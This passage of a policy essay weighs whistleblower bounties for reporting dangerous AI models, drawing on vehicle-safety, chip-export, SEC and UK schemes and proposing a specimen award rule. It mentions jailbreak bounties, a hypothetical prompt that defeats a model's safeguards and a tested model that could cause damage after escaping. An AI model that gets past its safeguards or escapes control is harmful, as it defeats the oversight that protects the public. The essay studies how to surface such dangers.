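In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled the regulator's allegations that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given it inaccurate information. Of the $210 million penalty, the companies paid $81 million in cash, had to spend $56 million on safety measures, and would owe the remaining $73 million only if they broke the agreement. A year later, the regulator paid Kim more than $24 million, or 30% of the cash. Thirty percent of the full $210 million would have been $63 million. A regulator may have good reasons to require safety spending instead of cash fines, but doing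 so also reduces the whistleblower's award unless the law counts that spending toward it.

This program suits AI better than the SEC's because it focuses on danger to people. A car can meet every technical standard and still have a safety defect. When a manufacturer learns of one, it must tell the regulator within five working days and recall the vehicles. Hiding a known defect is therefore a violation that can lead to a fine. A legislature could likewise require AI companies to report and fix any serious hazard they discover in a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports of certain incidents but don't create a general duty to withdraw a dangerous model.

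Even with that duty, a company that fixed the flaw promptly would owe no fine, so the person who warned it would get no award. The program is also slow. Kim waited five years, and the regulator did not issue final rules until December 2024, nine years after Congress created the program. Anyone who copies it for AI should write the essential rules into the statute.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

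The bounty proposal closest to AI that has advanced in Congress is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed unanimously in May 2026. It would reward people who report illegal exports, and is aimed mainly at AI chips. The Commerce Department could pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects because of their information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would run the program.

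Like the SEC program, this one would be open to people who aren't US citizens, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. It would improve on the SEC's rules by having no $1 million threshold, so a small fine could still lead to an award. It would also require the department to decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and, if it is, open an investigation. Sen. Mark Warner's office said in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that whistleblowers would get an update every 30 days, but the text the Senate passed requires one only every 90 days.

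The awards could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill. A $100 million shipment could therefore lead to a $200 million fine and an award of up to $60 million. IAPS also cites TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that reached the Chinese company Huawei through front companies. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, which would have supported an award of $300 million. The authorities learned of the violation only after an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart.

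Collecting such fines is harder. IAPS acknowledges that many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia who are hard for US enforcement to reach and unable to pay a large penalty, so a whistleblower could accurately report one and receive nothing.

The bill has weaknesses for employees too. It says the department "may" pay an award, so even a successful whistleblower can't count on one. Compliance staff can generally collect only under exceptions like the SEC's. One exception is for preventing "significant financial harm", so a threat to national security doesn't qualify on its own, although stopping such threats is the bill's purpose. As in the SEC program, an employee fired before she contacts the government might have no retaliation claim. An employee who wins a claim would get her job back with double back pay, but the bill doesn't mention equity.

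A House version would fix some of these problems. In June 2026, Republican Representative Thomas Kean proposed adding the program to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the department to pay eligible whistleblowers and explicitly protect people who report only to their employer. But it would restore a $1 million threshold.

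The bill has not become law on its own. A House committee approved a version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page. Kean's attempt to attach it to the defence bill seems to have failed at the first stage, since the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* list of floor amendments has a proposal on counter-drone technology under his name. In July, three other chip-control bills were due to join the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026) from Sen. Banks's office, which does not name this one. Its inclusion in the final defence act is possible but unconfirmed. Readers can check by searching the act for "Export Compliance Accountability Fund", the account from which the awards would come.

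If enacted, the program would mostly help people who work for chip suppliers, distributors and data centres. It would pay nothing to Ruth, whose evidence is about what a model can do.

### Why bug bounties are so much smaller

AI companies already pay outsiders who find certain faults. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got its model past ten safety questions about biology and chemistry. That year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a similar "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI also raised its top payment for an exceptional security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000.

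Under the break-even rule, such modest sums can work because the payment mainly has to cover the researcher's time. The company can rerun the prompt to check whether it succeeds, so a researcher who has found a real fault has a good chance of payment. The risk of retaliation is close to zero because the company invited the report.

Ruth's most valuable evidence is that her company had already seen a prompt defeat its safeguards, that managers approved the release anyway, and that the company then misdescribed the test. Outsiders might rediscover the prompt, but they could not find out these facts. Verifying this evidence requires internal documents and witnesses, and probably the legal power to demand them. The company also has a strong incentive to dispute it.

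Bug bounties can still reduce the number of reports a whistleblower program has to handle. An outside researcher who can reproduce a danger using the public version of a model can report it without risking a job or shares. A government could run its own bug bounty that pays tens of thousands of dollars for faults that companies ignore, and reserve much larger sums for evidence that only insiders have.

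### Who should pay

*A regulator* is best placed to pay insiders for evidence, because it can demand documents and test a model itself. But a fund that relied on AI fines would start out empty, and its income could be as erratic as BIS's penalties, which have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion a year since 2011, with a median of $29 million, according to IAPS. A regulator that can spend what it collects also has a reason to seek unjust penalties. IAPS would therefore limit the chips fund to awards and the running of the program, although the Senate's text allows any money left after awards to be spent on enforcement more broadly.

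*The company* can pay fastest and needs no new law. It could give a bonus to an employee whose warning led it to delay or change a release. But it would have to judge whether its own managers had made a dangerous mistake, and it would be less likely to pay the more embarrassing the report was. To avoid buying the employee's silence, the bonus must leave them free to go to the authorities.

*An independent fund*, perhaps with charitable donors, could pay for reports of hazards that break no law, without waiting for legislation. But it couldn't compel a company to produce evidence, and an employee who gave it secrets for money would risk a lawsuit. A competitor could also donate in the hope of buying damaging information. The fund could avoid most of these problems by never receiving the evidence itself and paying only after a public authority has confirmed a report.

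The most practical option is for a public agency to decide on awards and fund them with a levy on the largest AI companies. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $40 million a year from OpenAI alone, enough for eight awards of $5 million. The companies would pay the levy whether or not anyone had broken the law, so the agency could still reward an employee whose warning prevented a disaster.

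Paying bounties from a levy removes one protection against collusion. Beri and Baker point out that an award should always be smaller than the sanction, or a whistleblower and a wrongdoer could break the law together, report it and split the profit. Where there is no sanction, any bounty exceeds that limit. A frontier company is very unlikely to build a dangerous model to win $5 million, but two of its engineers might be tempted to remove a safeguard and report the resulting danger as if they had discovered it. The bounty's rules therefore have to exclude anyone who helped create a danger in order to report it.

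### A specimen rule

The following wording combines a fixed scale of payments with compensation for what the whistleblower loses. "Agency" means a public body with technical staff and the power to demand documents and test models.

1. *Eligibility.* Any person who works or has worked on a developer's AI, including a contractor or unpaid tester, may claim an award for original information given to the Agency voluntarily. Nobody may claim for a danger they created in order to report it, or for information they obtained by a crime.
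2. *Trigger.* The Agency will pay once it confirms that the information was substantially accurate and showed a danger listed in clause 3. The claimant need not show a violation, a fine or any actual harm. The Agency will decide within 90 days, and the claimant may treat silence as a refusal.
3. *Amount.* The award is $250,000 if the AI could plausibly have caused serious injury or $10 million in damage, $1 million if it could have killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, and $5 million if it could have killed more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.
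4. *Losses.* If the developer retaliates, the Agency will also replace lost pay and equity, up to $5 million, for anyone who had a reasonable belief in the danger, even if it proves mistaken. The Agency may recover this sum from the developer. The claimant will repay any part that a court later awards for the same loss.
5. *Fines.* If the information leads to a fine, the claimant may take 10–30% of the money collected instead of the award in clause 3, whichever is larger.
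6. *Several claimants.* People who report the same danger will share one award according to how much each contributed.
7. *Funding.* Each large developer will pay 0.1% of its annual AI revenue into a separate fund. The Agency may use the fund only for awards, replacement of losses and the cost of assessing reports. If the fund runs short, the Agency will delay payments but not reduce them.
8. *Appeal.* A claimant may appeal any decision, including the amount, within 60 days. A panel of one judge and two technical experts with no stake in any developer will decide within a further 60 days. Either side may then appeal to a court on a point of law.

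Clause 4 matters most to someone like Nina. If the Agency replaced losses only after confirming a danger, she would still bear her losses if she were sincerely wrong. With a 10% chance of confirmation, the award she needed would fall only from $5 million to $4.5 million. Paying for her losses as long as her belief was reasonable removes nearly all of her financial risk, provided the Agency can recognise retaliation. The awards in clause 3 then have to cover only what the Agency can't replace, such as a damaged career.

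Under this rule, Ruth would probably receive $250,000, because her model's attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The Agency would also replace her $1.2 million in unvested units. Marta's award is much harder to predict. She would get $1 million if the Agency thought the model she tested could have caused $100 million in damage after escaping, and $5 million if it thought the damage could have exceeded $1 billion. Because no accident has happened, the experts on the appeal panel would have to estimate the possible damage from the model's test results.

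## Protecting internal reporting and screening out weak claims

A bounty could change both how many people report dangers and how they report them. Critics worry that staff would submit weak or false claims, bypass their company's internal reporting channels, wait for a danger to grow, or lose their moral motive for speaking up. Most of the evidence comes from fraud cases, where a judgment or settlement eventually gives some sign of who was right.

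### Weak and false claims

Sending a tip takes little effort and a successful one may earn millions, so a bounty could attract people with rumours, grudges or invented stories. If it does, a larger reward should bring in more reports, but a smaller share of them should prove true.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often bring qui tam suits. In other industries they exposed only 14%. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies were. Frivolous suits, defined as those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, were less common in health care. But shareholders filed these suits,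 so they are weak evidence about how many false tips a reward attracts from whistleblowers.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) have better evidence in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012, a period in which three appeals-court rulings made such suits more lucrative in parts of the country. They compared courts bound by a ruling with other courts, before and after it. Higher rewards brought 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Those shares should have fallen if most of the extra suits were worthless.

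Still, fewer than 30% of the suits settled, which suggests to Dey and colleagues that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. These suits had already passed one filter, because lawyers had been willing to take them. An online form for tips about AI wouldn't have that filter.

False reports can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a company that hides a danger has a chance t of paying a penalty F, while an honest company has a chance f of paying it because of a false report. Honesty then saves the company

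(t − f) × F

With a $100 million penalty, t at 20% and f at 1%, honesty is worth $19 million. If a bounty raises t to 40% and f to 3%, honesty is worth $37 million. But if the bounty raises f to 25% instead, honesty is worth only $15 million, less than it was without the bounty.

In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati uses a fuller model to show that rewards work better than hiring investigators when the risk of false reports is small. *Of snitches and riches* (2018) adds that a higher chance of successful false reports may call for a larger reward. The formula suggests this is because an agency that penalises more honest companies must also catch more guilty ones to keep the same gap.

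*Whistle-Blower Protection* describes a laboratory experiment in which easily obtained, belief-based protection increased both true and false reports. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Stricter, fact-based protection reduced the problem. This counts against the reasonable-belief test, but a factual test could leave Ruth unprotected whenever experts disagreed about her model. The specimen bounty rule handles this by replacing the losses of employees who report on a reasonable belief, but paying awards only for confirmed dangers.

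### Bypassing the company

If a bounty is a share of a fine, an employee may lose it by giving her company the chance to fix the problem first. In Iwasaki's model (*How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, 2025), raising the reward for external reporting first makes internal reporting more likely, then less likely, until nobody does it. Above a certain amount, most employees would give up too much money by letting the employer avoid the offence. A program that pays for a confirmed danger even after the company has fixed it removes much of this conflict.

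In the qui tam data, 54% of employee whistleblowers (897 of 1,666) had reported internally first. That share did not fall when rewards rose, and the estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. About three-quarters of the people who won SEC awards in 2021 had also reported internally first. *Whistle-blowers' experiences in fraud litigation against pharmaceutical companies*, a small study that Dey and colleagues cite, found that nearly all insiders had first tried to fix matters inside the company.

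None of these figures includes complaints that companies resolved themselves, which are the ones a bounty might divert. Qui tam rewards also existed throughout the period, so the data can't show what happens when a government first introduces a bounty. Companies' own records would be a better test. If internal reports fell and reports to the agency rose after a bounty began, the critics would have a strong case.

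Companies influence this choice too. According to the whistleblowers' own court papers, companies ignored about 60% of internal reports, tried to cover up 10% and investigated only 6%. People whose companies took them seriously were less likely to sue, so companies' overall record is probably better. An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), found that staff were less likely to report internally where company governance was weaker. Skipping the company did not mean that a claim was weak. About 30% of suits filed without an internal report settled, compared with 25% of those that followed one.

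Managers may respond to a bounty by telling staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which very large rewards lead managers to withhold information about defects, so fewer people can fix or report them. The result is theoretical, but an AI company could easily limit access to its test results. A law could prevent some of this withholding by requiring companies to share safety results with everyone who works on a model's safeguards.

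Trust may also suffer. In a laboratory game, employees could report a manager's embezzlement. Giving them both anonymity and a guaranteed income deterred most embezzlement, but false reports rose and managers became less willing to cooperate with staff.

### Waiting for a danger to grow

If the award depends on how much harm a model could do, an employee might delay reporting a flaw until the model could do more harm. Suppose she finds a flaw that would earn her $250,000 today and $1 million in six months, once the company has connected the model to more of its customers' systems. Her expected award is higher if she waits, as long as the chance that nobody else reports first is above 25%. If each colleague who knows about the flaw has a 10% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that nobody else reports within six months is 53% with one such colleague but only 4% with five. The incentive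 to wait is therefore strongest when very few people know about the flaw, which is also when the public most needs the report.

There is little evidence that people delay reporting for the sake of a reward. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. But few could expect payment, so they had little to gain by waiting. The SEC has cut some awards because the whistleblower delayed, though people also delay out of fear. To test the objection, researchers would need to compare how long people waited to report known dangers before and after a reward increased.

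A program can remove most of the temptation by basing the award on how dangerous the model was when the claimant first had the evidence. In this example, she would get $250,000 no matter when she reported, minus a deduction for any unreasonable delay.

### Paying for a moral act

Offering payment might make reporting a risk feel like selling information. Someone who would have spoken up out of conscience may then stay quiet, or fear that colleagues will think she did it for the money. If this effect is strong, introducing a reward should reduce reporting, especially among people with moral motives.

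Experiments disagree on whether rewards increase reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken other motives. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which rewards discouraged reporting in some contexts. The best evidence from a real workplace comes from *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, in which Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on colleagues' attendance. Paying them reduced reporting when they had seen examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face.

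The difference is probably due to who gets hurt. The Afghan employees would have earned money by harming people they worked with, whereas Butler and colleagues studied wrongdoing that benefited a firm and harmed the public. Ruth's report is closer to the second case, although her managers could lose their jobs over it. An AI whistleblower program can reduce the discomfort by penalising the company instead of junior staff, and by letting whistleblowers decline the money or give it to charity. Describing part of the payment as compensation for a lost career may also help.

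### Why Britain rejected rewards and then reconsidered

Two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, rejected bounties after visiting American agencies. Their *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) argued that rewards could encourage malicious reports, tempt people to entrap others, make witnesses less credible in court, and undermine companies' internal channels. The regulators found "no empirical evidence" that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports. They also objected that rewards go to very few people, since less than 1% of their own whistleblowing cases led to fines.

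The visit took place in autumn 2013, when the SEC had made only a handful of awards, so the lack of evidence was a weak reason to conclude that rewards don't work. The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for whistleblowers, disputed the findings at length in *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018). *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards*, a commentary by Helena Wood for the British security think tank RUSI, cites Dey and colleagues' results to dispute the regulators' claims that rewards don't improve reporting and that they weaken internal channels.

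As Wood says, the evidence now counts against the regulators' first claim, and it counts less strongly against their second. It does not resolve their worries about entrapment and witnesses. They also complained that rewards do nothing for most whistleblowers, which is still true of any program that pays only after a fine.

British policy has since changed. The tax authority, HMRC, used to make small discretionary payments, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). The Independent's *HMRC launches US-style ‘reward’ scheme for exposing tax dodgers* reports that informants can now receive 15–30% of the tax recovered in cases of at least £1.5 million. In October 2026 the government began consulting on a reward scheme for the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing*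 (2026). Hodge's *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (2026) reports that the scheme would pay for information that leads to a company's conviction. White-collar crime lawyers called the step "inevitable", according to Hodge's *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (2026). Neither scheme would cover reports of a dangerous AI model if no law had been broken.

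### What carries over to AI

The finding that money brings insiders forward probably applies to AI, though engineers with millions in equity may need larger sums than the nurses and accountants in a typical fraud case. If AI companies ignore internal reports, employees will probably take their concerns to outside agencies, as employees in other industries do.

The evidence on false claims applies much less well to AI, because experts are far more likely to disagree about a model's test results than about an invoice. If the predicted harm has never happened, they can't use past accident rates to settle the disagreement. Honest engineers may therefore be wrong more often than honest accountants, and dishonest engineers may be harder to catch. AI tools also make it easy to write a convincing technical report about a danger that doesn't exist.

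Reviewers can reduce the disagreement by asking narrower questions. For example, they can test whether a skilled user can make the model write working attack code within 40 hours, instead of debating whether the model is dangerous. Two experts with no stake in any developer should answer separately, and a third should settle any differences. If the agency can reproduce the behaviour but the experts disagree about how much harm it could cause, the agency should pay the lower award instead of nothing.

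### Rules for claimants

*Reporting internally first* should earn credit but not be required. An AI program should copy the SEC's 120-day grace period for people who tell their company first, and could also add 10% to their awards. *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* instead proposes a penalty, capping awards at 10% for whistleblowers who sue without using internal systems. That penalty would fall hardest on staff at companies with poor internal systems, who have the best reasons to avoid them.

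*The company's time to act* should be much shorter than 120 days. Thirty days is reasonable for most reports, but the period should end at least a week before any release that the report concerns. An employee who goes to the agency earlier would lose only the 10% bonus.

*Urgent or concealed dangers* need an exception. An employee should keep the bonus if serious harm is imminent, if managers are hiding or destroying evidence, or if the report concerns the people who would handle it. According to Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, German labour courts long expected employees to report internally first, except when the crime was serious or the employer had ignored an earlier report. The EU's whistleblower directive lets people choose whether to report internally or externally first, which Bigus and Momsen think gives employers a reason to build better internal channels.

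*Staff whose job is to find risks* are the hardest group to write rules for. Excluding them from bounties would shut out most of the people who understand the danger. But if they could collect for every flaw they found, a tester might earn $250,000 for an ordinary week's work, or keep a finding from her employer until she had claimed the bounty. They should receive a bounty only if they reported the flaw internally and the company hid it, misdescribed it or failed to act in time, or if one of the urgent exceptions applied. Ruth and Marta could both qualify. The internal report must contain the main facts that the tester later gives the agency, so that she can't just send her manager a vague note that he will probably ignore.

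Knowingly false reports should carry a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable. If a fabricated report has a 2% chance of winning $1 million, it is worth $20,000 to the liar on average. If the agency catches one fabricator in ten, the penalty must exceed $200,000. The agency should have to prove that the person knew the report was false, because penalizing honest mistakes would deter the careful people it most needs to hear from.

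### Sorting 1,000 tips

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips in a year and 50 of them describe real dangers. The 5% share and the error rates below are assumptions. A specialist first spends four hours on each tip, then forwards 80% of the tips that describe real dangers and mistakenly forwards 10% of the rest.

The agency then has 135 tips to investigate, of which 40 describe real dangers and 95 are false alarms. It has already rejected ten other tips that described real dangers. About 70% of the tips that pass review are false alarms, even though reviewers reject nine out of ten baseless tips, because baseless tips are so much more common than well-founded ones.

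A full investigation takes 80 hours, confirms 80% of the real dangers that reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Each specialist works 1,600 hours a year. The table also shows the effect of an eight-hour first look, which sends 90% of real dangers and 4% of false alarms on to a full investigation.

| Tips and staff | First look | Investigations finished | Real dangers confirmed | Real dangers missed or waiting | False claims confirmed |
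|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tips, 5 specialists | 4 hours | 50 | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| 1,000 tips, 5 specialists | 8 hours | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 tips, 10 specialists | 4 hours | 135 | 32 | 18 | 5 |
| 1,000 tips, 10 specialists | 8 hours | 83 | 36 | 14 | 2 |
| 2,000 tips, 10 specialists | 4 hours | 100 | 16 | 44 | 4 |

Doubling the staff from five to ten nearly triples the number of dangers the agency confirms, because the first look uses up half of the smaller team's time. A more careful first look helps the larger team, because it saves more hours of investigation than it takes, but it leaves the smaller team no time to investigate anything.

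In the last row, a bounty doubles the number of tips and brings in reports of ten more real dangers, but the agency confirms only half as many dangers as before. It would need about 17 specialists to handle all the tips. At $400,000 each, they would cost $6.8 million a year, which the proposed levy on AI companies could easily cover. The agency should hire them before it advertises the bounty.

Investigating a false alarm usually costs less than missing a real danger. If a full investigation costs $20,000 and could prevent $10 million in damage, it is worth doing even when the chance that the danger is real is only 0.2%. This holds only if the investigation doesn't delay a release. A delay can cost the developer far more than $20,000, so the agency should need much stronger evidence before ordering one.

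The table's figures are for an agency that investigates tips in random order. The agency can do better by starting with the most severe dangers and the nearest release dates. It should also recheck some rejected tips to learn how many dangers it misses. With the four-hour first look, the agency rejects 865 of the first 1,000 tips. Ten of those are real, so a sample of 100 would contain only about one real tip. The agency would have to recheck several hundred to get a useful estimate.

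AI could make the initial review of complaints much shorter, but the agency should run the AI on its own computers and never use a developer's model to judge a complaint about that developer.

### Keeping secrets inside the channel

A bounty gives people a reason to submit as much proof as they can, which may include source code, security details or a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. If the agency leaks these, a competitor could copy the company's work, or a criminal could use the method before the company fixes the flaw.

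The agency can avoid collecting most of this material. On its first form, it should ask only what the model did, when, who else knows, and which documents would prove it. The agency can then use its legal powers to demand those documents from the company. It should request a wide batch, such as every safety test from the past three months, so that the request doesn't reveal who reported a particular test. Claimants should earn nothing extra for copying files themselves.

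Investigators can examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or on computers with no internet connection. Model weights should never leave the company. Everyone with access should hold no shares in any developer and be barred from joining one for a year or two. The agency should log every document they open.

The law also has to protect people who use the channel. Bigus and Momsen explain that the EU's trade-secrets directive allows disclosures made in the general public interest. Under the whistleblower directive, people can also avoid liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. German trade-secrets law is narrower, and by their account even knowledge of unlawful conduct can count as a trade secret. A European program would therefore need an explicit immunity for confidential reports, as an American one would.

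A secure channel creates a new risk, because an agency that stores descriptions of unfixed flaws in the most capable models is an obvious target for spies. The agency should delete working attack methods once it has confirmed the fix and no longer needs them as evidence. Before then, it may need to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw, which it can do without naming the company or the person who reported it.
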